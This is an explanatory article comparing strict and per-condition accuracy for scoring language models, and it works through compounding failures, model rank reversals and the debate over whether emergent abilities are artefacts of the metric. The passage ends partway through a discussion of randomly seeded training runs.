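# Strict accuracy and per-condition accuracy: how the choice of metric changes what tests of language model reasoning show

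## Two ways to score the same answers

A language model is a program trained on large quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. With further training, it can answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Researchers measure how well it does these things with benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for turning the model's answers into a number. The choice of rule can substantially change what researchers conclude.

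The choice matters most when a task sets several conditions at once. A condition is any requirement that a grader can check separately: a constraint in a request, a digit of a sum, a move in a puzzle, a fact in a chain of reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model for a birthday invitation that stays under 80 words, gives the date as 14 June, tells people to reply by email and contains no exclamation marks. That request sets four conditions, and a few lines of code could check each of them. Suppose also that the model writes five invitations, with these results:

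| Invitation | Under 80 words | 14 June | Reply by email | No exclamation marks | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 of 4 |

Two of the five invitations meet every condition in the request, so the model's strict accuracy is 40%. But across all five invitations the model met 17 of the 20 conditions, so its per-condition accuracy is 85%.

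To write the two scores as formulas, let m be the number of answers and k the number of conditions per task, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if answer i meets condition j and 0 if it does not. Then:

strict accuracy = (1/m) × Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₖ)

per-condition accuracy = (1/mk) × Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₖ)

The only difference between the two formulas is that strict accuracy multiplies the scores for each condition, while per-condition accuracy adds them. One failed condition therefore makes the strict score zero but lowers the sum by only one point. Papers use many names for the pair, including hard and soft satisfaction rate, prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, and task-level and constraint-level pass rate.

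Per-condition accuracy depends on how the evaluator divides a task into conditions, while strict accuracy mostly does not. If the grader checked each invitation's day and month separately, the model would meet 22 of 25 conditions, and per-condition accuracy would rise from 85% to 88%. Strict accuracy would stay at 40%.

Per-condition accuracy is also ambiguous when tasks have different numbers of conditions. If one task has two conditions, both met, and another has eighteen, none met, then averaging the two tasks' fractions gives 50%. Counting all conditions together gives 2 out of 20, or 10%, which is lower than the strict accuracy of 50%. Papers use both versions and do not always highlight which one they chose.

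Programming benchmarks have long used both metrics, with test cases as the conditions. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 programming problems, with an average of 21.2 test cases per problem in the test set. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model of the time, passed 14.7% of the test cases and fully solved 3.9% of the problems. On competition problems, it passed 6.5% of the test cases and solved none of the 1,000 problems. The team reported both scores because programs often pass some tests but miss the corner cases, so strict accuracy "may currently obscure model improvements". They expected that later work might use strict accuracy alone once models became good enough.

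*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, dropped the average and reported only strict accuracy on the same problems. The average is still in use, though. In *ReCUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) had models rebuild a missing file in a real code repository. They report both scores, arguing that each test exercises a different use of the file, so a partial pass means that part of the file works. When models were given the whole context in one prompt, GPT-5 did best of the eight tested, passing every test on 37.57% of the files.

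Strict accuracy can count wrong answers as correct if its list of conditions is incomplete. Some APPS problems had only two test cases. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the twelve such problems where GPT-Neo's solution passed both tests, and eight of the solutions were wrong.

### What the average leaves open

Two sets of answers can have the same per-condition accuracy but different strict accuracy. In the table of invitations, the three misses fall on three different invitations. If all three fell on invitation 5, the model would still meet 17 of 20 conditions, and its pass rate on each condition would not change. But its strict accuracy would rise from 40% to 80%.

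The range of possible strict accuracy widens as tasks have more conditions. If a model answers 100 tasks with ten conditions each and meets each condition 90% of the time, it misses each condition ten times, for 100 misses in total. Per-condition accuracy is 90% however the misses are distributed, but strict accuracy is 90% if they all fall in the same ten answers and 0% if every answer has one.

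The general limits follow from the same reasoning. Strict accuracy can never exceed the pass rate on the hardest condition, because an answer that meets everything also meets that one. And it can never fall below 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, because each miss spoils at most one answer. (If the failure rates add up to more than 100%, the lower limit is simply zero.) With pⱼ for the pass rate on condition j:

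max(0, 1 − Σⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) ≤ strict accuracy ≤ the smallest pⱼ

The limits on strict accuracy are close together only when failures are rare relative to the number of conditions. If per-condition accuracy is 99%, strict accuracy can be anywhere from 90% to 99% with ten conditions, and anywhere from 0% to 99% with a hundred.

Predicting strict accuracy from the separate pass rates requires an assumption about how failures are related, usually that they are independent. Under that assumption, strict accuracy is the product of the pass rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, called the independence prediction. For ten conditions at 90%, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Compounding is a fall in strict accuracy that comes only from this multiplication, where the model gets no worse at any condition but has more chances to fail.

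The prediction also depends on how the pass rates are measured. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models a writing task with one to ten added instructions, such as including a keyword or avoiding a punctuation mark, and checked each instruction with a program. When they predicted strict accuracy at ten instructions by multiplying pass rates measured in the same ten-instruction prompts, the prediction was off by 0.02 on average over six models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used pass rates measured with each instruction on its own, it was off by 0.34.

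So multiplying worked well, and the error came from the numbers being multiplied. In a companion test on code style, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 20% of the time when five other rules came with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. This kind of drop is a combination failure, meaning that the model handles conditions worse together than apart. Compounding cannot explain it, because the pass rate on the condition itself has fallen.

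### When the two scores rank models differently

Suppose two imaginary models attempt tasks with ten conditions each. Model A meets each condition 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. Model B answers 60% of tasks perfectly and fails every condition on the rest. Model A has a per-condition accuracy of 90% and a strict accuracy of 35%, while Model B scores 60% on both. A is therefore 30 points ahead on per-condition accuracy but 25 points behind on strict accuracy.

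Nothing about the models has to change for the order to flip. The number of conditions is enough:

| Conditions per task | Model A, strict | Model B, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 59% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 60% |

Per-condition accuracy is 90% for model A and 60% for model B in every row. Which model is better depends on how useful a partly correct answer is to the person asking.

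Real models produce similar reversals, though for messier reasons. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested fifteen models on requests with one to twelve constraints, all checked by programs. One sample request calls for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences, using no word longer than eight letters, and including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trade places between the two rankings:

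| | GPT-5.4 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-condition accuracy, all requests | 35.6% (12th) | 46.4% (6th) |
| Strict accuracy, all requests | 23.2% (6th) | 12.4% (12th) |
| Per-condition accuracy, one constraint | 77.6% | 62.4% |
| Per-condition accuracy, twelve constraints | 14.4% | 37.3% |

Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.4 Pro behaves somewhat like model B. It refuses about half of the feasible requests that it fails, and a refusal misses most of the conditions at once. The Llama models almost never refuse, so their missed conditions are spread over many answers.

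The last two rows of the table show that GPT-5.4 Pro does better than the other model on short requests and worse on long ones. Most of a model's strict score comes from short requests, where a perfect answer is within reach, while each long request adds many conditions to the per-condition score. So some of the reversal probably also comes from combining requests of different lengths into one figure, and would occur even if neither model ever refused.

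Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro makes an even bigger jump in the same data, from 11th by per-condition accuracy to 3rd by strict accuracy, but this is an artefact that Vasileva traces to formatting. The model put its answer between the required markers only 47% of the time. When it didn't, the checking programs could grade its working notes along with the answer, and those responses tended to fail many conditions together. The correctly marked responses tended to pass all of them.

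The two scores can also rank models in the same order, as Harada and colleagues found for the models they tested. If models differ mainly in how often they make mistakes, and their mistakes are distributed in similar ways, a model with a higher average will usually have a higher strict score too.

### Why the independence prediction misses

Model B is an extreme case of clustered failures. It passes each of the ten conditions 60% of the time, so if failures were independent, its strict accuracy would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Its actual strict accuracy is 60%, about a hundred times higher. When failures cluster on the same answers, more of the other answers pass every condition, so strict accuracy is higher than the product of the pass rates.

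Failures often cluster because several conditions depend on one feature of the answer. Vasileva measured this with a correlation coefficient that is 0 when two conditions fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together. The average over 601 pairs of conditions was weak, at 0.067. But it was 0.50 for the pair "write exactly this many sentences" and "make the first letters of the sentences spell this word", because an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both.

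Strict accuracy can also fall below the product of the separate pass rates when instructions interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions and set aside the 15 that no answer could satisfy, such as valid JSON (a data format) with markdown headings. Some of the remaining pairs still failed far more often than expected from their separate pass rates. For the five invitations, the pass rates of 80%, 100%, 80% and 80% multiply to 51%, while strict accuracy is 40%, but five answers are too few for that gap to mean anything.

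Pooling, or averaging over models, tasks or lengths with different success rates, can make the prediction miss even if every model's failures are independent. Suppose two models attempt tasks with eight conditions, and one passes each condition 90% of the time and the other 10%. With independent failures, the strong model's strict accuracy is 0.9 to the eighth power, about 43%, and the weak model's is practically zero, so their mean strict accuracy is about 21.5%. A prediction based only on the mean pass rate of 50% would be 0.5 to the eighth power, about 0.4%. The observed figure is about 55 times the predicted one, which looks like strong evidence of clustering even though the failures are independent.

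With eight conditions, raising a model's pass rate from 50% to 90% adds 43 points of strict accuracy, while lowering it from 50% to 10% can remove only the 0.4 points that were there. Averaging the pass rates before multiplying ignores this difference, so the prediction is too low.

In Vasileva's data, fifteen models given requests with eight constraints met 40.7% of the constraints on average and satisfied all eight on 5.7% of requests. If each constraint were met independently at the average rate, the models would satisfy all eight on less than 0.1% of requests. Making the same calculation for each model from its own pass rate and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, mostly because of GPT-5.5, which met 80.2% of the constraints. Pooling over models therefore accounts for a good part of the discrepancy, but the observed rate is still nearly four times the predicted one. Some of the remainder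 must be clustering, and some is pooling over requests, because a request with eight easy constraints is much more likely to be fully satisfied than one with eight hard ones.

That second kind of pooling makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. If some tasks are easy for a single model and others are hard, its failures will be concentrated in the hard tasks and appear clustered in the overall figures. This clustering may disappear once the tasks are grouped by difficulty. How finely the evaluator divides the data therefore partly determines whether failures count as dependent.

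Variation in task length can have the same effect. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to grade answers to requests with requirements such as keeping a persona or writing for a given audience. Fourteen models met an average of 90.6% of these requirements, and the average task had 6.8 of them. If every task had the average number of requirements, the independence prediction would be a pass rate of about 51%. The weakest model passed 53.0% of tasks and the strongest 76.5%, so every model beat the prediction. Differences between models cannot explain why even the weakest did. But the tasks had from one to twenty requirements, and the short tasks raise the mean pass rate by more than the long ones lower it.

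### Two disputes that depend on the score

Researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Some have reported emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones with a jump that could not be predicted from the smaller models' results. Others reply that strict accuracy can jump even when accuracy on each condition improves steadily, in which case the metric produces the apparent suddenness. The dispute then depends on whether any jumps remain under scores that change gradually.

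The other dispute is about longer tasks. On puzzles and long calculations, strict accuracy often falls to near zero as the number of steps increases. Some researchers attribute this to a limit on the models' ability to reason, while critics blame the scoring. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 90% of ten-step tasks entirely right, 37% of hundred-step tasks and less than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks, even though it is as accurate on the last step as on the first. A model that loses track of the problem halfway through could get the same three scores.

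## GPT-3 arithmetic: the argument that sudden abilities come from the metric

The dispute about sudden abilities started with arithmetic. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a family of language models with different numbers of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reports results on 2,000 random problems of each type, counting only exact answers as correct. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. The next largest, with 13 billion, got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and under 10% of every other kind of problem.

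*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this jump with a much steadier trend. A model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the text that actually comes next, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose abruptly instead. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. The paper compares this contrast to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

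The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers assembled to test language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the 450, explains that tasks relying on knowledge or memory improved gradually, while the breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or brittle metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the BIG-Bench team also saw the jumps disappear under smoother metrics that gave partial credit.

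*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave emergent abilities their usual definition. Models score at the level of random guessing until they reach some threshold size, then score well above it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The paper's arithmetic example, from BIG-Bench, combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until 68 billion.

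Wei and colleagues had already written that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small improvements look like a jump. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among LaMDA models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the metric was an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. And on three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the jump appeared under every score BIG-Bench offered, including ones that give partial credit.

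An earlier result suggested more gradual progress. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) charts the probabilities that GPT-3 models of each size gave to possible answers to "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models shifted probability towards multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave high probability to the right answer. Exact-match scoring would show only the last of these changes.

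### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) expresses the suspicion about metrics as a mathematical model that works at the level of tokens. Tokens are the short chunks of text (a word, part of a word, a few digits) that a language model produces one at a time.

The model starts from the smooth trend. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, with a positive constant c and a negative exponent α:

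loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting one token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the grader gives credit only if all of them are right. The independence prediction from the previous section, with tokens as the conditions and L in the place of k, then gives the chance of an exact match:

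exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, this is simply the number of wrong tokens, so it carries the same information as per-condition accuracy:

token edit distance(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

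With L = 5, the two scores respond very differently to the same progress:

| Success per token | Exact match on five tokens | Expected token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 10% to 50% removes two wrong tokens on average, and so does raising it from 50% to 90%. If token errors are independent, the first improvement raises exact-match accuracy by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 56.

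The next table applies the formulas to an imaginary family with c = 1 billion and α = −0.5, at the four sizes of GPT-3 that Schaeffer and colleagues could test:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Success per token | Exact match on five tokens | Expected token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.69 | 18% | 0.02% | 4.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.88 | 42% | 1.2% | 2.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.39 | 68% | 14% | 1.6 |
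| 175 billion | 0.08 | 93% | 69% | 0.4 |

The exact-match column alone can make the ability seem to appear suddenly after the third model, partly because the largest model is 26 times as big as the one before it. With no models in between, a gradual improvement and a sudden jump would look the same. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one of three causes of apparent emergence, along with the choice of metric and a shortage of test data.

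On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic axis, multiplying more tokens together moves the curve to the right without making it steeper, because the factor L can be absorbed into the constant c. In the imaginary family, a model's exact match on five tokens equals the single-token success of a model 25 times smaller. Longer answers therefore push small models into the flat part at the bottom of the curve, while the steepness of the climb depends on α, the rate at which the loss falls. If the loss on some task fell slowly, this mathematical model would not predict a sharp jump at any answer length.

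The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote, but they defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the same general shape as the published ones. The multiplication is exact for any one answer if each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it, as in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). That leaves the use of a single success rate for every token as the questionable part, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is also empirically false.

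GPT-3's original scores fell much faster than a constant per-digit accuracy would predict. The largest model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, or about 93% per digit if the answer has three digits. At that rate it should get about 75% of four-digit additions right, but it got 25.5%. Counting the three-digit answer as one token and the four-digit answer as two gives a prediction of 64%, which is still far too high. So longer numbers made each part of the sum harder, as well as adding more parts. The errors were also not independent, since the GPT-3 team often found that the model had failed to carry a 1, which links one column to the next.

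### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 because OpenAI sold access to it, so they could collect the models' answers themselves. They gave the four model sizes two kinds of problem, multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They then scored the same answers with both metrics.

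The GPT-3 family's exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit targets jumped only at the larger models. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, they improved steadily with model size, and the distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the target. Both graphs show the same models, so the difference in shape has to come from the scoring.

Berti and colleagues object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. In their example, 4237 + 5487 = 9724, an answer of 2724 is only one edit away if each digit is a token, but it is wrong by 7,000. That is a good reason not to use the metric to compare models' arithmetic. The objection matters less here, because the test only needs a score roughly proportional to the rate of token errors, which edit distance provides.

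Berti and colleagues also point out that the edit-distance curves are visibly irregular and that Schaeffer and colleagues report no statistical test of how well their model fits the data. This seems to me the more serious problem, and the small number of GPT-3 models makes it worse. Four models are enough to show that edit distance has no jump as large as the one in exact match, but too few to show that progress between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters was smooth under either score.

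### How a small test turns low accuracy into zero

If the formula is right, small models should have very low but nonzero exact-match scores. Whether a test can detect this depends on its resolution, the smallest difference it can measure. With n questions, the score can only move in steps of 1/n. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions, so the lowest possible score above zero was about 3%.

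A model whose true accuracy is one problem in a thousand will score exactly zero about 90% of the time on a 100-problem test, and about 14% of the time even on a 2,000-problem test. When it scores zero, it looks the same on a graph as a model that cannot do the task at all.

On a small test set, exact match is more likely than per-token scoring to miss partial ability. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time, independently, has an expected exact-match score of 0.24% on five-token answers, so it will probably get none of 100 problems entirely right. But about 150 of the 500 tokens in those answers will be correct, and per-token scoring counts them.

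Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems and measured exact match again. All the models now scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target grew longer, as the formula predicts. Berti and colleagues object that plotting these results on a logarithmic scale hides the jump, since going from under 10% to nearly 100% is still a large gain. Berti and colleagues are right about the gain, but the extra data is evidence against a different claim, that the smaller models lacked the ability and so gave no warning of it.

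Hu and colleagues increased the resolution further without changing the metric. They had a model attempt a problem until it produced a correct answer, for up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate from the number of attempts. Small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates grew steadily with model size. From models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, the team predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would pass 5.987% of the time on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The measured rate was 5.990%.

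Hu and colleagues' method also did fairly well on Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that researchers often cite as emergent. The 2.4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 0.26%, and the two versions of the method predicted 0.24% and 0.31%. But on five of eight tasks that test learning from unusual examples, success grew faster than the power law predicts. Hu and colleagues prove that combining several steps that each follow the law can't cause this acceleration.

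### Where the jumps appear in BIG-Bench

Most other models with reported emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if small models really lack an ability, the jump should appear under any reasonable metric, but if the metric creates the jump, such jumps should be concentrated in a few metrics.

To find candidates, they used the BIG-Bench team's emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. The typical change is the square root of the median squared change, and the emergence score is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst one. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, so the range is 85 points, the typical change is 10, and the emergence score is 8.5.

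Of the 39 metrics that task creators preferred, at most five showed any emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues then checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand and found that the jumps appeared under only four metrics. Exact string match and multiple choice grade together accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

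These figures support the argument less strongly than they first seem to:

- The cut-off was strict. Berti and colleagues report that a case had to score above 100 to count as emergent, and they think scores from 20 to 100 could reasonably count too. Their own example, with a leap from 20% to 90%, would miss either bar.
- The 92% needs a comparison. If most BIG-Bench results used the same two metrics, most jumps would fall under them even if the metric had no effect.
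- Poor resolution can inflate the emergence score. If most of the small models score exactly zero, the typical change is zero, and any later success makes the emergence score infinite.

Some of the original breakthroughs may come from small test sets, which supports the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues. They also warn that, with so many comparisons, some will show a jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes around 88,000 combinations (the paper gives a figure of about a million).

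Schaeffer and colleagues also respond to Wei and colleagues' finding that performance still jumped under metrics that give partial credit. Two of the metrics in that comparison, BLEU and ROUGE, score a model's text by the word sequences it shares with reference answers. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both and found that they drop sharply when the token error rate rises slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give a perfect answer zero. If the model correctly writes "hello there general", there are no four-word sequences to match, so the whole score is zero. Partial credit alone therefore doesn't make a metric smooth. The simulations don't cover BLEURT, though, which was also in the comparison.

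### Replacing a threshold with the Brier score

Each multiple choice question has only one condition, so multiplying probabilities across conditions can't explain a jump in accuracy. The jump would come from a threshold instead, because a model gets credit only when it gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and four models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 40%, 49%, 51% and 60%. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The grade changes between the second and third models, where the probability rises by only 2 percentage points, compared with 9 points at each of the other steps.

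The Brier score removes the threshold. For a question with two outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the correct one, so lower is better. The four models would get 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16. With more than two options, the usual version adds up the squared errors over all of them:

Brier score = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability on option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

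LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-Bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore tasks on which it had shown sudden gains under multiple choice grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues note that this covered only three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, did not look emergent under multiple choice grade either. That leaves two convincing cases, enough to show that a threshold can produce a jump but too few to show how often this happens.

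### Creating jumps in vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the argument in reverse by trying to create emergence in image models. They chose these models because, to their knowledge, researchers had not observed abrupt gains in them.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they scored each network by the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly for some cut-offs.

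The other two experiments used strict accuracy. Networks that classify handwritten digits improved gradually when Schaeffer and colleagues scored one digit at a time, but seemed to improve suddenly when the networks got credit only for classifying a whole group of digits correctly. The same thing happened with transformers, the type of network behind language models, when they classified sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

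These results show that a metric can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump in quite different kinds of network. They don't show that this happened in any particular language model, because the researchers chose scores and cut-offs to produce the effect.

### How far the argument reaches

Together, the tests show that the same outputs can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly or gradually depending on the metric, and that this explains some of the best-known examples of sudden emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, writing that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" and that nothing in their paper rules out real ones.

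*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, presents a bolder version of the argument to the public, quoting Schaeffer as saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". This also requires that some smooth score lies beneath every important ability and that people can use it to forecast the score they care about. For GPT-3 arithmetic, the researchers found the smooth score after they had answers from the largest model.

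Wei made both points in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and he saw no use in giving 37 more credit than −2.591. He agreed that a smooth score would be very valuable if it predicted exact match in larger models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team had found that the loss improved steadily, but they still could not predict from the small models when the jump would come. Hu and colleagues' later forecasts partly address this, but they cover only a few tasks and models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

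Schaeffer himself later found that a smooth score doesn't solve the problem of predicting performance on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. This fell to about 40% of questions when the probabilities were rescaled so that the listed options added up to 100%, and using the Brier score made almost no difference. The rescaled probability also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate as models grow.

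Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gives an analogy in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete in training jumps a little higher each month, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once her usual height gets near a metre. Measuring the height would have shown her progress all along. Barak argues that for many real tasks, nobody knows in advance what corresponds to the jump height, because it isn't clear how to break the task into simpler parts whose improvement one could predict.

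The stronger reading would also fail if some jumps remained under scores that use neither a threshold nor multiplication. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics.

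## Sudden gains that remain under continuous metrics

A continuous metric is a score that changes gradually with the model's output probabilities. If even one sudden gain remains under such a metric, then metrics do not produce every sudden gain. This would not refute the more limited claim that Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023.

Several teams have reported jumps that remain under continuous metrics. Some compared models of different sizes, some followed one model through its training, and some trained the same model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Emergence is usually defined in terms of model size, so a jump during training or between seeds is only indirect evidence about it.

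### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, or checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size, the results for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

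On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Two of these four, MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), contain four-option exam questions. The other two are GSM8K, a set of English maths word problems, and its Chinese translation.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a built-in threshold, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss neared 2.2, but the Brier score was already improving before that point.

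They argue that this early improvement does not come from answering the questions better. Suppose two models ignore the question. One always puts 100% on option A, and the other puts 25% on each option. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, both get 25% of questions right, but their Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by learning to spread its probability evenly, without using the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge of the answers, and the checkpoints did not get below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

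Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 rescoring of Google's LaMDA models, in which switching to the Brier score turned jumps into gradual improvement. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, because one of the smallest model's scores is otherwise implausibly low. Guessing would then score 0.25 on questions with two options and 0.16 on questions with five, and only the largest LaMDA model would have done better than guessing. If they are right, the smooth curves mostly show small models getting closer to chance, which challenges the 2023 evidence itself.

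On the basis of these results, they propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With L for the loss, η for the threshold, and a scale on which guessing counts as zero:

performance(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. When the amount of training data is fixed, the loss depends on the number of parameters N:

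L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A threshold in loss therefore produces a threshold in size. But the size threshold moves if developers train on more or better data, which fits the finding that LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. However, loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in these models does not correspond to 2.2 in a model trained on different text.

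A defender of the metric explanation can reasonably object to the word "jump", because scores climb gradually after the threshold as the loss falls. Only a bend in the curve remains under a continuous metric. The bend still matters for forecasting, because an observer could not predict from the flat part when the climb will start.

Other explanations are weaker. A shortage of test questions can't explain the flat part on MMLU, because Du and colleagues used 14,042 questions. With that many, pure guessing would score within about 0.7 points of 25% in 95 of 100 tests, so any hidden gain must have been tiny. (On C-Eval, with 1,346 questions, the margin is about 2.3 points.) The answer format can't be the whole explanation either, because models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts. But the team reported only exact match for the maths problems,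 so compounding over several steps could still account for those two thresholds.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most scaling curves show one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size on the same addition task, varying only the random seed. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly.

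With two clusters, the shape of a scaling curve depends partly on chance. If the run at one size falls in the bad cluster and the run at the next size falls in the good one, the curve jumps. On a second task, counting from one number to another, the team found that one seed produced a jump and another produced a nearly straight line, with the same data and training settings. Yet the share of addition runs that got more than 20% of the test sums right mostly grew gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

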